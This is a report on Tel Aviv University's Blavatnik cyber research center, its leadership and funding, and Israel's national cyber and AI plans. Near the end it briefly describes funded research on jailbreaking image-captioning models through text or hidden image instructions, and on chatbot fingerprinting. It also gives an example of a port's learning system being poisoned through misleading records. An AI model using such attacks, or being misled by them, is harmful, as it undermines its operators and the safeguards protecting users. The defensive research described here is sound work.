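# Tel Aviv University's Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center and Israeli policy on AI security

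## What the Center and the Workshop are, who runs them and who pays

The Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (the Center) and the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop for Science, Technology and Security (the Workshop) are linked bodies at Tel Aviv University. Isaac Ben-Israel, a retired major general, founded the Workshop in 2002 and the Center in 2014, and heads both. The Workshop publishes policy papers on national security and holds conferences. The Center awards research grants in cyber security and AI, takes on commissioned research and hosts Cyber Week, an annual international conference.

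The Center and the Workshop matter for AI policy because they have such close ties to the Israeli government. Ben-Israel led the task force behind Israel's 2011 national cyber policy and co-led the one that produced a national AI plan in 2020. The AI plan was about "secured intelligent systems", its term for AI and related technologies with protection against attack from the start. The term reflects Ben-Israel's background, as he came to AI through weapons research and cyber defense.

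### AI security and alignment

AI security means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and dealing with how attackers and defenders use AI. Alignment concerns whether a system pursues the aims its makers intend. If an outsider tricks a hospital's AI system into giving up patient records, the hospital has a security problem. It would have an alignment problem if the system worked toward a goal its designers did not want, even though nobody had interfered with it.

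The Center works mostly on security. Its *2025 Impact Report* gives examples of new grants, including ones for countering AI-generated misinformation and securing medical data in clinical AI systems. Yossi Karadi heads the National Cyber Directorate, the agency responsible for Israel's civilian cyber defense. At Cyber Week in November 2026, he warned that Iran is trying to acquire AI tools for cyberattacks and that attackers have a significant advantage, according to The Yeshiva World's *CYBER WARNING*.

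In practice the two subjects overlap. A month earlier, the Directorate had warned world leaders that humans are close to losing control of AI agents and models, and Karadi had urged them to set clear sovereign limits, according to Yaniv Halperin's *The Cyber Directorate Warns World Leaders* (2026). Loss of control is a standard worry of alignment researchers, but this warning came from an agency whose job is defending networks.

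### From the Workshop to the Center

Ben-Israel launched the Workshop in 2002, the year he left the military, together with the university's Harold Hartog School of Policy and Government and its Security Studies Program. According to the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *About* page, its purpose is to explore the links between science, technology and security. Its main fields are cyber security and space. AI is on a list of other topics that also includes missiles, robotics and nuclear energy. The Workshop has held more than 115 conferences and seminars, attended by military officers, politicians, academics and company executives.

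The Workshop became involved in government early through space policy. Its researchers began working on the subject in 2005, the year Ben-Israel became chair of the Israel Space Agency. In 2009 President Shimon Peres and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu set up a task force on the country's space program. Ben-Israel, who already chaired the agency, led the task force jointly with Menachem Greenbloom, the director of the Ministry of Science. The government received their recommendations in June 2010 and began a new space program in 2012.

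The cyber task force of 2010 drew on the Workshop too. A note at the front of its report, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *The National Cyber Initiative* (2011), credits the Workshop with cooperating in the writing. The report recommended a new office under the prime minister, the National Cyber Bureau, which opened in 2012 and later became part of the Directorate. In 2014 the Bureau became the founding partner of a research center directed by Ben-Israel, who had proposed creating the Bureau.

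The Jerusalem Post's *TAU establishes new center for Cyber Interdisciplinary research* described the Center as a joint effort with the Bureau that would bring in some 40 researchers already at the university. Ben-Israel argued that the subject needed law, business, philosophy and the social sciences as well as computer science, mathematics and engineering. The article did not mention Len Blavatnik, the industrialist for whom the Center is now named. His family foundation announced its gift on September 10, 2014, and Netanyahu dedicated the Center within a week at the university's annual cyber conference.

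The event had a strong military emphasis. It took place shortly after that summer's fighting in Gaza. Globes' *Israel sustained cyber-attacks in Gaza operation* reported that Netanyahu used his speech to credit spending on Iron Dome, Israel's rocket-interception system, with keeping the economy running. Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, gave the keynote. When it announced the launch, Tel Aviv University (2014) wrote that the Center's "breakthroughs" had attracted partners such as the US Air Force and NATO. The Center had only just opened, so the university was presumably counting earlier work on campus.

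The Center is better understood as a research fund and conference office than as a large laboratory. Less than two years after its founding, Israel Defense's *About the Nature of Cyber Warfare* reported that the Center "employs about 250 researchers". Most of them were probably grant holders and affiliates with jobs elsewhere, because an earlier version of the Center's *About Us* page, from May 2025, also gives 250 as the number of researchers it had funded since 2014. According to Cyber Week's website, the executive who manages the Workshop's events has also managed the Center since 2014.

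### Isaac Ben-Israel

Ben-Israel was born in Tel Aviv in 1949. He joined the air force in 1967 and served for 35 years, in operations, intelligence and weapons development. He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy at Tel Aviv University and received his doctorate there in 1988. Most of the dates below come from his official biography on the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop's *Chairman* page.

| Post | Years |
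|---|---|
| Head of military research and development, Israeli military and Defense Ministry | 1991–1997 |
| Head of MAFAT, the Defense Ministry's directorate for weapons research and development | 1998–2002 |
| Head of the Workshop | since 2002 |
| Chair of the Israel Space Agency | 2005–2022 |
| Member of the Knesset (parliament) for the Kadima party | 2007–2009 |
| Cyber adviser to Prime Minister Netanyahu | 2010–2012 |
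| Chair of the National Council for Research and Development | 2010–2016 |
| Director of the Center | since 2014 |
| Co-director of the national AI task force | from 2018 |

Ben-Israel, now a professor emeritus, still holds the two university posts. The university's Barak Leadership Center listed both titles on its page about him in May 2026, and the Center's *About Us* page still named him as its leader that August, when he was 77. Dan Blumberg succeeded him as chair of the Space Agency in July 2022, although the Center's *Management* page still listed Ben-Israel as the agency's chair in July 2026.

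He also has business interests. According to his biography, in 2003 he founded RAY-TOP, a firm that advises governments and industries on technology and strategy, and he has a sister company in Singapore. The same biography lists him as a partner in Cyber Security Group since 2016 and in The Floor Cyber since 2018, an adviser to the company Cyber 2.0 since 2019, and board chairman of Arma Ferrea & Arma Magna. He has also been a director of Diamond Capital in Singapore, where he holds public appointments, including a seat on the board of the state research agency A*STAR. He sat on the board of the defense manufacturer Israel Aerospace Industries from 2000 to 2002, while he was still running MAFAT.

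It is hard to establish how many of these roles he still holds, so it is safest to treat them as roles he has held. The biography lists them under "current positions", but the same list includes a seat on the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, which finished its work in 2019. A biography from Lahav, the university's executive-education arm, also lists the Cyber Security Group and RAY-TOP roles, but it doesn't help date them because it lists him as chair of the Space Agency too.

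A partner in a cyber security firm who also directs a fund for cyber research has at least a potential conflict of interest. The biographies name the firms but not their clients, and they contain no evidence that any of the firms has done business with the Center. How much the overlap matters depends a good deal on who else helps make the Center's decisions.

### Who governs the Center

The Center's activity report for 2014–2016 describes four bodies: an executive management that ran the Center, a scientific committee of university faculty, an advisory board, and a steering committee of representatives from the university and the National Cyber Bureau. The steering committee approved the budget and the research selected for funding.

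The advisory board included the serving head of MAFAT, Ben-Israel's old post, and a former commander of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. Unit 8200 intercepts communications, and Who Profits' *Repression Diplomacy* (2021) describes it as the main body responsible for Israeli cyber offense. The steering committee was the stronger link to the state because it gave a government office a share of the power to approve or refuse academic research, while the advisory board only gave advice.

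Who Profits, a research group critical of Israeli companies' part in the occupation of Palestinian territory, objects to this arrangement. It argues that the private cyber industry depends on public support from military intelligence, universities and the government, and describes "revolving doors" between the army and the companies. It also cites veterans of Unit 8200 who said the unit's intelligence is used for political persecution. On this view, a university that takes in the unit's alumni and the ministry's money helps build the industry and lends it respectability.

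The people who built the Center see these close ties as its purpose. Joseph Klafter, then the university's president, said at the launch that Israel needed to "strengthen the links between academia, government and business" against cyber threats. Ben-Israel's biography goes further, claiming that his work took cyber matters out of the hands of the intelligence and security sector and made them a civilian issue, including in education and research. That claim has some support, since the Bureau was a civilian office and the Center funded lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. But the head of MAFAT and a former commander of Unit 8200 were odd choices as advisers if the aim was to reduce the security sector's control. The critics' argument concerns the system as a whole, and showing that the Bureau's vote steered the Center's research toward military purposes would require evidence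 about particular grants.

In December 2024 the Center's *Scientific Faculty* page listed Ben-Israel and his deputy director, the electrical engineering professor Avishai Wool, as members of the scientific committee. By February 2026 the Center's *Scientific Committee* page named seven faculty members, but not Ben-Israel or Wool. The committee's duties include examining research proposals and proposing the criteria for the research fund, so the change gives the director a less direct role in choosing grants.

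It is less clear what happened to the steering committee. The current *Scientific Committee* page says the faculty members have the power to examine proposals, but not who approves them. Neither that page, the current *About Us* page nor the *2025 Impact Report* mentions a steering committee, an advisory board or the Directorate. The government may have given up its vote, or the Center may have stopped publicizing it.

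### Who pays

State money came through the Bureau. At the launch in 2014, the university announced that the Bureau had chosen it as the site of a "National Cyber Center" and had committed "major funding over the next five years", but gave no sum. The Jerusalem Post put the Center's research fund at an initial NIS 10 million a year, roughly $2.8 million at the time. Hayadan, an Israeli science news site, quoted Eviatar Matania, who headed the Bureau, as saying that the government had allocated $75 million for five research centers, including the one in Tel Aviv.

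An even split of Matania's figure would give each center $15 million, close to the total for five years at NIS 10 million a year. Both figures come from announcements, and the grants that followed were smaller. By May 2025 the Center counted $8 million in research funding since 2014. Some of the difference may have gone to conferences, visiting scholars and teaching, since the Post described the fund as money for the Center's activities in general. The Bureau may also have paid less than it promised.

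The private money comes from the Blavatnik Family Foundation. Len Blavatnik is an American and British industrialist who founded Access Industries, a holding group that owns Clal Industries in Israel. His foundation says it has given Tel Aviv University $65 million since 2014, but that sum paid for the Blavatnik Initiative, a university-wide program that includes the Center.

The first gift, of $20 million, went to five programs. Tel Aviv University's *The Blavatnik Family Foundation Announces $20 Million Gift to TAU* (2014) lists them as a drug discovery center, a computer science research fund, the Center, grants for student films and a fund for recruiting faculty. The Center was to use its part for research, position papers and 16 to 20 scholarships. The university did not publish how much each program received, but the amounts were almost certainly unequal, since the gift had to cover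 both equipment for a drug research laboratory and student film grants of $2,000 to $5,000.

A second large gift followed in May 2018. Tel Aviv University's *Blavatnik Family Foundation announces $16 million grant to TAU* (2018) names the same five beneficiaries, though news coverage can leave the impression that the cyber center received the full $16 million. The Jerusalem Post's *Blavatnik Family Foundation awards $16m. to Tel Aviv University* reported that the grant was in addition to earlier gifts of more than $40 million.

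In August 2022 Blavatnik renewed his support for the five programs and made his first gift to the university's Center for AI and Data Science, founded the year before. Tel Aviv University's *AI Center at TAU Receives Boost from Blavatnik Family Foundation* (2022) called the pledge "large" but gave no amount. The AI center co-funded the Center's six research grants in 2025, so some of Blavatnik's money may reach cyber researchers through the AI center as well as through the Center itself.

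The Center also works for outside clients. It offers governments policy advice and commissioned research, and sells executives a course in cyber security. It helped the World Bank build a method for judging how well sectors of an economy, such as electricity or health care, can withstand cyberattacks. By the end of 2023, the partners had drawn up plans for Georgia, Tajikistan and countries in West Africa. The Center's impact report describes the project but does not give the fee.

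## Writing national plans for cyber security and AI

An Israeli prime minister who wants a plan for a new technology can get one through a national initiative, a temporary task force of volunteers from government, the military, universities and industry. The volunteers split into teams that each study part of the subject, and the leaders combine the results in a report. The government then decides whether to adopt the report and whether to create an agency to carry it out.

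The volunteers who write these plans do not control whether the government acts on them. Ben-Israel's cyber task force of 2010–2011 led to a government decision and a new agency within about a year of its report. The government never discussed the report of the AI task force that he and Eviatar Matania led from 2018.

### The cyber task force of 2010–2011

Ben-Israel wrote a letter warning of the danger from cyberattacks well before Israel had a national policy on them. In 2010 Netanyahu asked him for a plan. The task force that prepared it drew its members from the main Israeli bodies working on cyber research, development and defense. Its subcommittees examined how the country could protect itself and how the economy and universities could benefit, so the plan was partly an industrial policy from the start. Globes' *Gov't sets up national cybernetic taskforce* described measures to train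 more students, improve university research facilities, remove obstacles to exports and have the defense establishment give private companies more help. Ten years later Ben-Israel told The Jerusalem Post that the recommendations "were not limited to technology".

According to Digital Watch's *Israel national cybersecurity strategy*, the government adopted the main recommendation, to create a National Cyber Bureau, in Resolution 3611 on August 7, 2011, and the bureau began work in January 2012.

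The Israeli government's resolution gave Ben-Israel a good deal of influence over the Bureau, though he did not run it. It required the Bureau's head to submit a work plan within 90 days, following principles Ben-Israel had outlined. The first item was to approach the Council for Higher Education and its Planning and Budgeting Committee, which set policy and budgets for Israeli universities. The Bureau also had to promote legislation and act as a regulator in fields related to cyber security.

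The Bureau set policy, but officials concluded that the country also needed a body to run day-to-day cyber defense. In February 2015 the cabinet approved a National Cyber Authority to deal with attacks as they happened and operate an emergency response center (Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Cabinet approves establishment of National Cyber Authority*, 2015). In December 2017 the government merged the Bureau and the Authority into the National Cyber Directorate (Rojkes Dombe, *Israel to Unify National Cyber Units*, 2017).

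### The AI plan of 2020

Netanyahu turned to the same people for AI. Matania had headed the Bureau, so both leaders of the new initiative had helped build the cyber policy they now hoped to copy. After a brainstorming meeting in February 2018, the head of the National Security Council, an advisory body in the prime minister's office, appointed the two men in May, and the work started in July. Hundreds of experts volunteered for about two years in 14 teams, according to the State Comptroller of Israel's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of the country's preparations. The teams fell into three groups, and one team covered the government sector.

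Most of the teams finished in early 2019, according to the Comptroller's full report in Hebrew. Their leaders showed Netanyahu a draft that May, previewed it at the university's AI Week that year and gave the head of the National Security Council a final draft in December. Repeated elections and then the pandemic delayed the last step. When the report by Ben-Israel, Matania and their coordinator, Lihie Friedman, came out in September 2020, much of the teams' work was about a year and a half old. Tel Aviv University's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems* (2020) lists it as a special report of the Workshop, so the plan written for the government is also a university publication.

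The aim was to make Israel, within five years, one of the world's top five countries in AI and related technologies, including autonomous systems, sensors, computing infrastructure and quantum technology. In a letter to Netanyahu that September, Ben-Israel and Matania wrote that Israel could become a world leader only if the government treated AI as critical to the country's future, funded it accordingly and set up a dedicated administration to run the national plan.

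The plan would have cost NIS 10 billion over five years. Each year, the government was to redirect NIS 1 billion from existing spending and add NIS 1 billion of new money. The 2019 draft had put the government's investment at NIS 1–2 billion a year, according to Globes' *Israel's national AI plan unveiled*, so the final request was at the top of that range.

The report called for the state to regulate AI as little as possible and to rely on self-regulation where it could. In cyber security, by contrast, the Bureau had been a regulator from the beginning. A month after the report, *Harnessing Innovation* (Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, 2020) explained the Israeli approach to a Council of Europe committee on AI. It drew largely on the report and discussed human rights, ethics, and how to use AI's opportunities while addressing its risks.

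Israel got light regulation of AI partly because its government did not make a decision. The ministries of innovation and justice had drawn up principles for AI regulation, but the government had not approved them by the end of the State Comptroller's audit in March 2024. The usual argument for light regulation is that early rules can hold back an industry the state is trying to build, but the Comptroller argued that the lack of regulation created risks of its own and that Israel had fallen behind the European Union.

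### What "secured" means in the plan

The initiative's name refers to intelligent systems, which the full Hebrew report defines as computer systems that generate new knowledge and work autonomously and "intelligently". The word "secured" reflects a warning in the 2020 report that people give up some control when they depend on computers, and give up more when algorithms modify themselves. Hostile actors can exploit that loss of control.

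If a port used a learning system to choose which containers to inspect, a smuggler could file enough misleading shipping records to gradually train the system to classify certain cargoes as safe. The smuggler would not have to break into a computer or change any code, so defenders who look mainly for intruders and malicious software could miss the attack. Port staff who no longer chose the containers themselves might not notice it either. The authors asked the National Cyber Directorate to update its defense doctrine for intelligent systems, presumably with such cases in mind.

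A self-modifying algorithm can also drift from what its makers intended even if nobody attacks it, which is an alignment problem. Giving the task to the National Cyber Directorate meant treating loss of control mainly as a weakness for an enemy to exploit.

### Can Israel repeat its cyber success?

The plan mainly argued that the state had helped make Israel a leader in cyber security and could do the same in AI. It supported this with figures on cyber exports and investment in Israeli cyber companies.

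The figures show that Israel has a large cyber industry, but not how much of it the 2011 policy created. Check Point, the country's best-known cyber security company, was founded in 1993, and the military was training people in the relevant skills long before the Bureau existed. Demand for cyber security was also rising around the world. Separating the policy's effect from these other causes would have required a comparison, for example with Israel's share of the world market before 2011 or with countries that had similar industries but no such plan. Two of the authors had also designed or run the policy they were judging.

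Exports are a poor measure of how well a country defends itself, because an industry can do well while the government neglects its own preparations. Ynet's *Government indifference, exposed databases* reported that from about 2013 to mid-2025, prime ministers held only one Security Cabinet discussion on cyber threats, in 2018. Israel also held no national cyber drill in the six years before the war that began in 2023. When officials did run a tabletop exercise, in November 2024, no political leader took part.

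Even if the 2011 cyber policy worked, AI may be harder. The authors admitted that Israel was starting late. In December 2020 a second committee, led by former Google Israel executive Orna Berry, concluded that the country was already falling behind others and that within a few years the gap might be impossible to close. In June 2026 The Jerusalem Post's *Israel attempts to catch up in AI* asked how officials would deal with the challenges that make AI harder for Israelis than cyber security.

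Developing AI can cost far more than developing cyber security. A cyber company needs skilled people and fairly ordinary computers, while training large AI models takes huge numbers of specialized processors and the electricity to run them. According to the estimate in Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, the 100,000 Nvidia processors that Israeli officials wanted in 2026 would cost about $13.5 billion, 180 times the $75 million announced in 2014 for five cyber research centers.

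AI is comparable to cyber in one respect, which is that Israel still has the talent that its cyber industry drew on. In the 2024 edition of the Tortoise index, which ranks countries on AI, Israel did well on human capital and on research and development. It came 26th on infrastructure, 32nd on government strategy and 65th on operating environment, and these weaker scores are mostly in areas where the state has a large role.

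A top-five ranking in the same index is weak evidence about a plan. Israel ranked 12th in 2019 and fifth in 2020 and 2021, so it reached the target in 2020, the year the report came out, before the government had acted on it. (These rankings are from the Comptroller's full Hebrew report; the English summary gives fifth place for 2019.) Israel then fell to seventh in 2023 and ninth in 2024. The Comptroller attributed part of the decline to the government's failure to lead a national program. That is plausible, but the index also grew from 62 countries to 83, and other countries were investing heavily.

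### The dispute over a new agency

The volunteers disagreed about who should run the program. Most members of the government-sector team opposed creating a new agency, but Ben-Israel and Matania recommended one and told Netanyahu in their letter that the program's success depended on it.

Later events gave the two leaders a strong argument. In 2021 the government made an existing body, the Ministry of Innovation, responsible for AI policy. In 2024 the State Comptroller found that the ministry had not led national work on AI, and that nobody had overall responsibility for planning, budgets and supervision. The structure carrying out the government's AI decisions was voluntary and had no authority over budgets.

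Israel's National AI Directorate arrived in 2025, and some of its problems were predictable. It invited bids for a quantum computer even though the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds technology companies, already had a national quantum program and its own call for proposals. A senior figure in the quantum sector told Globes that the lack of coordination was embarrassing potential foreign partners. Officials in the Finance Ministry's budget department were also doubtful, because the directorate shared responsibility for buying processors with older bodies.

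The timing probably made this worse, because by 2025 the older bodies had spent four years running their own AI programs. An agency founded in 2020 would have had fewer programs to work around. Still, a new agency would not have guaranteed clear responsibility, since the cyber agencies had also needed a merger.

### What governments adopted instead

The Comptroller found that nobody had presented the 2020 recommendations to the government, and that no authorized government forum had discussed or funded them. Globes blamed political upheaval. The Comptroller held the head of the National Security Council responsible for not seeing the report through to a government discussion, and called the delays administrative and unrelated to the volunteers' work.

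Governments turned to other plans, all of which had a different origin.

| Plan | Money requested | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Israel and Matania, September 2020 | NIS 10 billion over five years | Never discussed it |
| Berry committee, December 2020 | NIS 5 billion | Approved about NIS 1 billion, in 2021 and 2023 |
| Nagel committee, 2025 | NIS 25 billion over five years | Set up the National AI Directorate with a much smaller budget |

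Berry's committee worked for the TELEM Forum, in which state bodies, including MAFAT, pool money for research infrastructure. In August 2021 Naftali Bennett's government approved a first phase of the committee's recommendations, with NIS 550 million for 2021–2023. *Government Resolution No. 212* also required the innovation minister to write a national plan that took account of international AI principles, such as the OECD's.

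The minister launched that plan in July 2022. The ministry named the initiative among the work it had drawn on, which is the clearest official sign that the 2020 report had some effect. But the plan stalled after the government changed at the end of the year.

The Berry program received money, but the bodies in charge were slow to use it. By the end of 2023 they had signed agreements for only NIS 220 million of the NIS 550 million. The worst shortfall was in computing, where they had signed agreements for NIS 30 million of NIS 270 million. The Comptroller found that MAFAT had not met its commitment to build infrastructure for training large models. MAFAT signed a NIS 37 million contract for a Hebrew and Arabic language model on December 31, 2023, the last day of the first phase. The government approved a second phase in February 2023, but the partners did not sign an agreement on it until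 September 2024. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) then announced that the second phase would run until 2027 with NIS 500 million.

The Comptroller described the two phases together as about a tenth of the amount requested in the 2020 initiative. This somewhat overstates the gap, because half of the request was a redirection of existing spending. The government approved about a fifth of the NIS 5 billion of new money in the plan.

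In 2025 Netanyahu received another plan, from a committee under Jacob Nagel, a reserve brigadier general. INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* lists the Ben-Israel and Berry plans as its predecessors. The committee proposed 60,000 processors, a national language model and an AI headquarters in the Prime Minister's Office. Critics objected that the committee had not weighed the costs against the benefits, according to CTech's *Nagel Committee submits AI report to Netanyahu*.

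The government created the headquarters, now called the National AI Directorate. The government allotted NIS 120 million for 2025–2026 and promised to approve a multi-year plan within 120 days, according to Port2Port's *National AI Hub Launched by Israeli Government*. Officials announced the new agency on October 12, 2025, according to J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026), and ministers approved a preliminary work plan in May 2026. The full program, which Israel National News reported on June 16, 2026, took at least twice the promised 120 days.

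The AI Directorate closely resembles the dedicated administration that Ben-Israel and Matania had wanted, though it came five years late. Its head, Erez Askal, is a reserve brigadier general who commanded Unit 9900, the military's visual intelligence unit. The ambition is also similar. JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse* quoted Netanyahu as saying the goal was to make Israel "a global leader".

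The budgets are harder to compare. Globes put the agency's 2026 budget at NIS 3 billion, more than the NIS 2 billion a year in the 2020 plan, but reported that the government had moved in NIS 1.1 billion previously approved for higher education and that the Finance Ministry had cut an expected increase. The program that Askal presented in August had no itemized budget. It included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for eighth and ninth graders and a plan to bring 100 scientists back to Israel, three of whom had agreed to come. According to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026), the agency launched an institute in November to work on nine national challenges, including health care and education, and aimed to complete five missions within a year.

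Security remains a large part of the case for state action. The 2020 authors worried about hostile actors exploiting Israel's AI systems, but Askal has emphasized the danger of foreign control. In November 2026 Askal warned that Israel could lose its sovereignty to the foreign companies that supply AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces sovereignty threat from foreign AI control, AI chief warns*. The AI Directorate has invited proposals for an Israeli language model, partly because a foreign supplier might cut off access. Yet as of August the government was planning to put its new supercomputer in another country. Supporters told Globes that building abroad would be much faster, while critics said it would leave a critical government resource dependent on a foreign state.

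## Choosing and funding research on cyber and AI security

The Center can fund research without waiting for a cabinet decision. It publishes a call for proposals, a committee of professors chooses among them, and the winners do the work in their own departments. It has funded about 100 projects this way, on subjects ranging from power grids to public shaming on social media. Protecting AI itself became a major theme only with the 2025 grants, and the Center has published very little on it.

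### From call to grant

The Center's *Call for Research Proposals 2015* invited proposals from academic staff at Tel Aviv University and their collaborators in Israel and abroad. A senior member of the university's staff had to lead each project, but a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher could apply alone with a letter of support from a senior staff member. The maximum grant rose with the number of investigators and the range of their disciplines.

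| Type of project | Maximum grant | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | NIS 80,000 | One year |
| One investigator | NIS 250,000 a year | Four years |
| Two or more investigators | NIS 600,000 a year | Four years |
| Three or more investigators from different disciplines | NIS 1 million a year | Four years |

The early rounds also had a higher limit, NIS 1.2 million a year, for research with a company. In response to the 2016 call, for example, Avishai Wool and the Israeli avionics company Astronautics proposed a system to detect cyberattacks on the data links inside military aircraft.

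Applicants first sent referees a two-page description, a budget, their CVs and a statement of their other funding. Those who passed this stage wrote a fuller proposal, and the academic committee could ask to meet them. Exploratory projects usually skipped the second stage. The call for proposals described the academic committee's decisions as final, though the steering committee, which included government members, also had to approve the research.

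Under the rules, a project could spend its whole grant on scholarships for graduate students, but no more than 10% on equipment and literature. Columbia University's *A grant from the Blavatnik Interdisciplinary Cyber Research Center (ICRC)* describes a typical use. Hanoch Levy of Tel Aviv and two colleagues received a grant to study how to place resources in cloud computing systems and power grids so that they can withstand attacks. Most of the money was to fund one postdoctoral researcher for about two years.

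In the early rounds the Center funded 56 of 101 proposals, and this 55% success rate is high for a competitive research fund. One likely reason is that only one university's staff could lead projects, which limited the number of applicants.

Some of the winners also helped run the Center. Its *Funded Research* database includes a project on a theory of "cyber power" by Ben-Israel and Lior Tabansky, a researcher at the Center, and at least three projects by Wool, who became deputy director. Eviatar Matania, who had headed the National Cyber Bureau, received a grant to study why China, Russia and the United States could not agree on rules for cyberspace. Israel has few specialists in these subjects, so some overlap is hard to avoid. But the 2015 call had no rule on conflicts of interest, and the database omits most dates, so it is often unclear what posts the winners held when they applied.

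The calls covered a wide range of subjects from the beginning. The 2015 call listed 22 topics, including ethics, economics and law enforcement, and "Cybersecurity and artificial intelligence" was last on the list. The Center's *Call for Research Proposals 2019* was open to applicants from any discipline, including the arts and medicine. By 2025 AI was in the title of the call, which was for research on "Cybersecurity, AI, Intelligent Systems, and Digital Trust". In its *Call for Research Proposals 2025 results*, the Center said it had chosen the winners for their scientific merit, interdisciplinary approach and potential impact.

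### Technical and financial research

Most entries in the database describe what the researchers planned to do. A few also report what they found.

Yehuda Afek and Anat Bremler-Barr wanted to stop attacks on the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. In a "random subdomain" attack, the attacker floods the system with requests for made-up addresses, such as x7q.example.com and k2p.example.com. Servers cannot reuse stored answers because nobody has asked for those addresses before. Counting requests is a poor way to spot the attack because a popular website also gets many, though mostly for the same few addresses.

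Afek and Bremler-Barr therefore designed algorithms that estimate how many distinct addresses people request under each domain, using a fixed amount of memory. They built a detection system around the algorithms and reported that it was effective in experiments. In their entry, they thank the Center's fund for making the research possible, so this is one of the clearest cases of the Center paying for a finished technical result.

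Roy Zuckerman of the university's business school studied whether hackers try to obtain companies' results before they are published. Using data from a large maker of networking equipment, he found that attempted hacks on the headquarters of public companies rose by up to 60% in the two weeks before quarterly earnings announcements and returned to normal a day after the announcement. Private companies, which have no publicly traded shares, showed no such pattern.

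This is good evidence that hackers want the information, but weaker evidence that they profit from it, because Zuckerman found no significant abnormal returns in the companies' shares before the announcements. Most of the attempts may have failed, or the hackers may have traded too little to move the price.

Eli Amir and Shai Levi studied whether companies hide cyberattacks from investors. They compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. They concluded that companies under-report attacks, and that regulators who want investors to know about them should consider stricter disclosure rules. Such a study has to estimate the extent of under-reporting indirectly, because the data don't include attacks that outsiders never discover.

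Amir Globerson, Matan Gavish and Ronen Talmon worked on industrial control systems, the computers that run power stations, dams and water utilities. They assumed the worst case, in which an attacker has already taken control of a plant and hijacked its sensors. Operators might then see normal readings while a pump overheats. The researchers proposed a system that would still detect the takeover from the sensor data, as a last line of defense. The database does not include a result, so it is unclear how well the idea worked.

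Other grants had only a loose connection to security. In one project, a master's student, Shahaf Donio, built a statistical model to map who was using Tel Aviv's digital services, where and why (Tel Aviv University, 2018).

### Policy research

The Center's policy projects have mostly been about how states behave in cyber conflicts. Amir Lupovici asked how far the United States, Israel, Turkey, China and Russia had adopted strategies of cyber deterrence between 1999 and 2014, and whether deterrence reduced attacks. Deterrence normally works by threatening to retaliate, which is difficult if the victim cannot tell who was responsible. Lupovici covered this difficulty, known as the attribution problem, in a 2014 article on the Center's *Publications* list. Success is also hard to measure, because an attack that never happened may have been deterred or may never have been planned.

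Gil Baram studied how states deny responsibility for cyberattacks. She asked whether deniability makes governments more aggressive, and whether it helps explain why cyberattacks have not led to long conventional wars. With Udi Sommer, she also examined why governments choose particular strategies in cyber conflicts, including whether to keep attacks secret. A government that admits it was attacked can rally allies against the attacker, but it also reveals a weakness and may come under pressure to respond.

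Deganit Paikowsky received a grant for a similar project, "Confess or Deny?". Its database entry repeats the abstract of Lupovici's deterrence project almost word for word, probably by mistake, so it does not show what she set out to test.

Tabansky's work is the most directly relevant to Israel's hopes of repeating its cyber success in AI. In one funded project, Tabansky argued that the factors usually credited for that success (military technology, entrepreneurs or a strong computer industry) themselves had a deeper cause. Tabansky looked for it in the links between cyber policy and Israel's grand strategy, its overall approach to national survival. If that is right, a new agency and a budget for AI would reproduce only part of what made the cyber policy work.

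Tabansky also led the project behind the Center's work for the World Bank. Most methods for assessing cyber security cover one organization at a time. His is based on the claim that resilience depends on how organizations interact, so strengthening one does not strengthen the whole sector in proportion. A hospital with excellent defenses, for example, still has to close its operating rooms if the electricity company fails. He and his colleagues published the method in two journal articles, in 2024 and 2025.

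### Research on AI security

Several of the Center's earlier projects used AI as a tool. Lior Wolf proposed using neural networks to search software for bugs by generating unusual inputs likely to reach untested parts of a program. In 2021, according to the Center's list for that year, Wolf and two colleagues published a way to recover encryption keys with deep learning. The method is a "cold boot" attack, which works because memory chips hold some of their data for a short time after a computer loses power.

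Protecting AI systems was a smaller interest. The 2019 list includes a paper by Adi Akavia and colleagues on training and using a simple machine-learning model without exposing private data to a malicious server.

The six grants of 2025 dealt with AI much more directly. Three were for protecting AI models and the systems built on them:

- **Jailbreaks.** Raja Giryes is working on models that describe images. Attackers can "jailbreak" such a model, meaning that they get around its safety rules, with instructions written in text or hidden in an image file. Giryes plans to train models against attacks of this kind. The same project aims to stop models from describing things that are not in the picture, partly by removing details from the training captions that a model cannot reliably see.
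- **Fingerprinting.** Mahmood Sharif and Bremler-Barr want to identify which language model is behind a chatbot by asking it harmless questions and studying its answers and response times. They then plan to survey chatbots in public use and estimate the risks. Attackers could also use fingerprinting, to learn which known weaknesses to try, and the proposal promises to limit harmful side effects.
- **Stolen models.** Yaniv Harel of the Center and Liron David are trying to build cryptographic keys into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Ordinary encryption protects a stored file, but a model usually has to decrypt its weights in order to run. Harel and David want to keep the weights disguised even then, and to measure how much performance this costs.

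Two other grants were about the misuse of AI. Tomer Geva and Ariel Goldstein plan to distinguish people from machines by giving both about 50 tests of cognitive bias, or systematic errors in judgment. They expect AI models to make different errors from people. The method could be useful where machines can now pass older tests, such as picture puzzles on websites. But someone could train a model to copy human errors, and the method's success will depend on how hard that is.

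Irad Ben-Gal's project would use language models to answer Russian misinformation about the war in Ukraine. In a pilot experiment, people rated messages that used propaganda techniques such as repetition and scapegoating. One AI agent would write replies using the best techniques, another would write ordinary replies, and simulated pro-Russian users would react to both. The project would end with a live experiment on the social network X. This is the most troubling of the six projects, because a system that learns which propaganda techniques work best could spread false claims as easily as correct them.

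The sixth grant went to Nachum Dershowitz for a multi-round game in which agents follow different ethical theories, such as utilitarianism, and sometimes face opponents who try to exploit them. The project is closer to alignment than to security because it concerns which principles an AI developer might want a system to follow.

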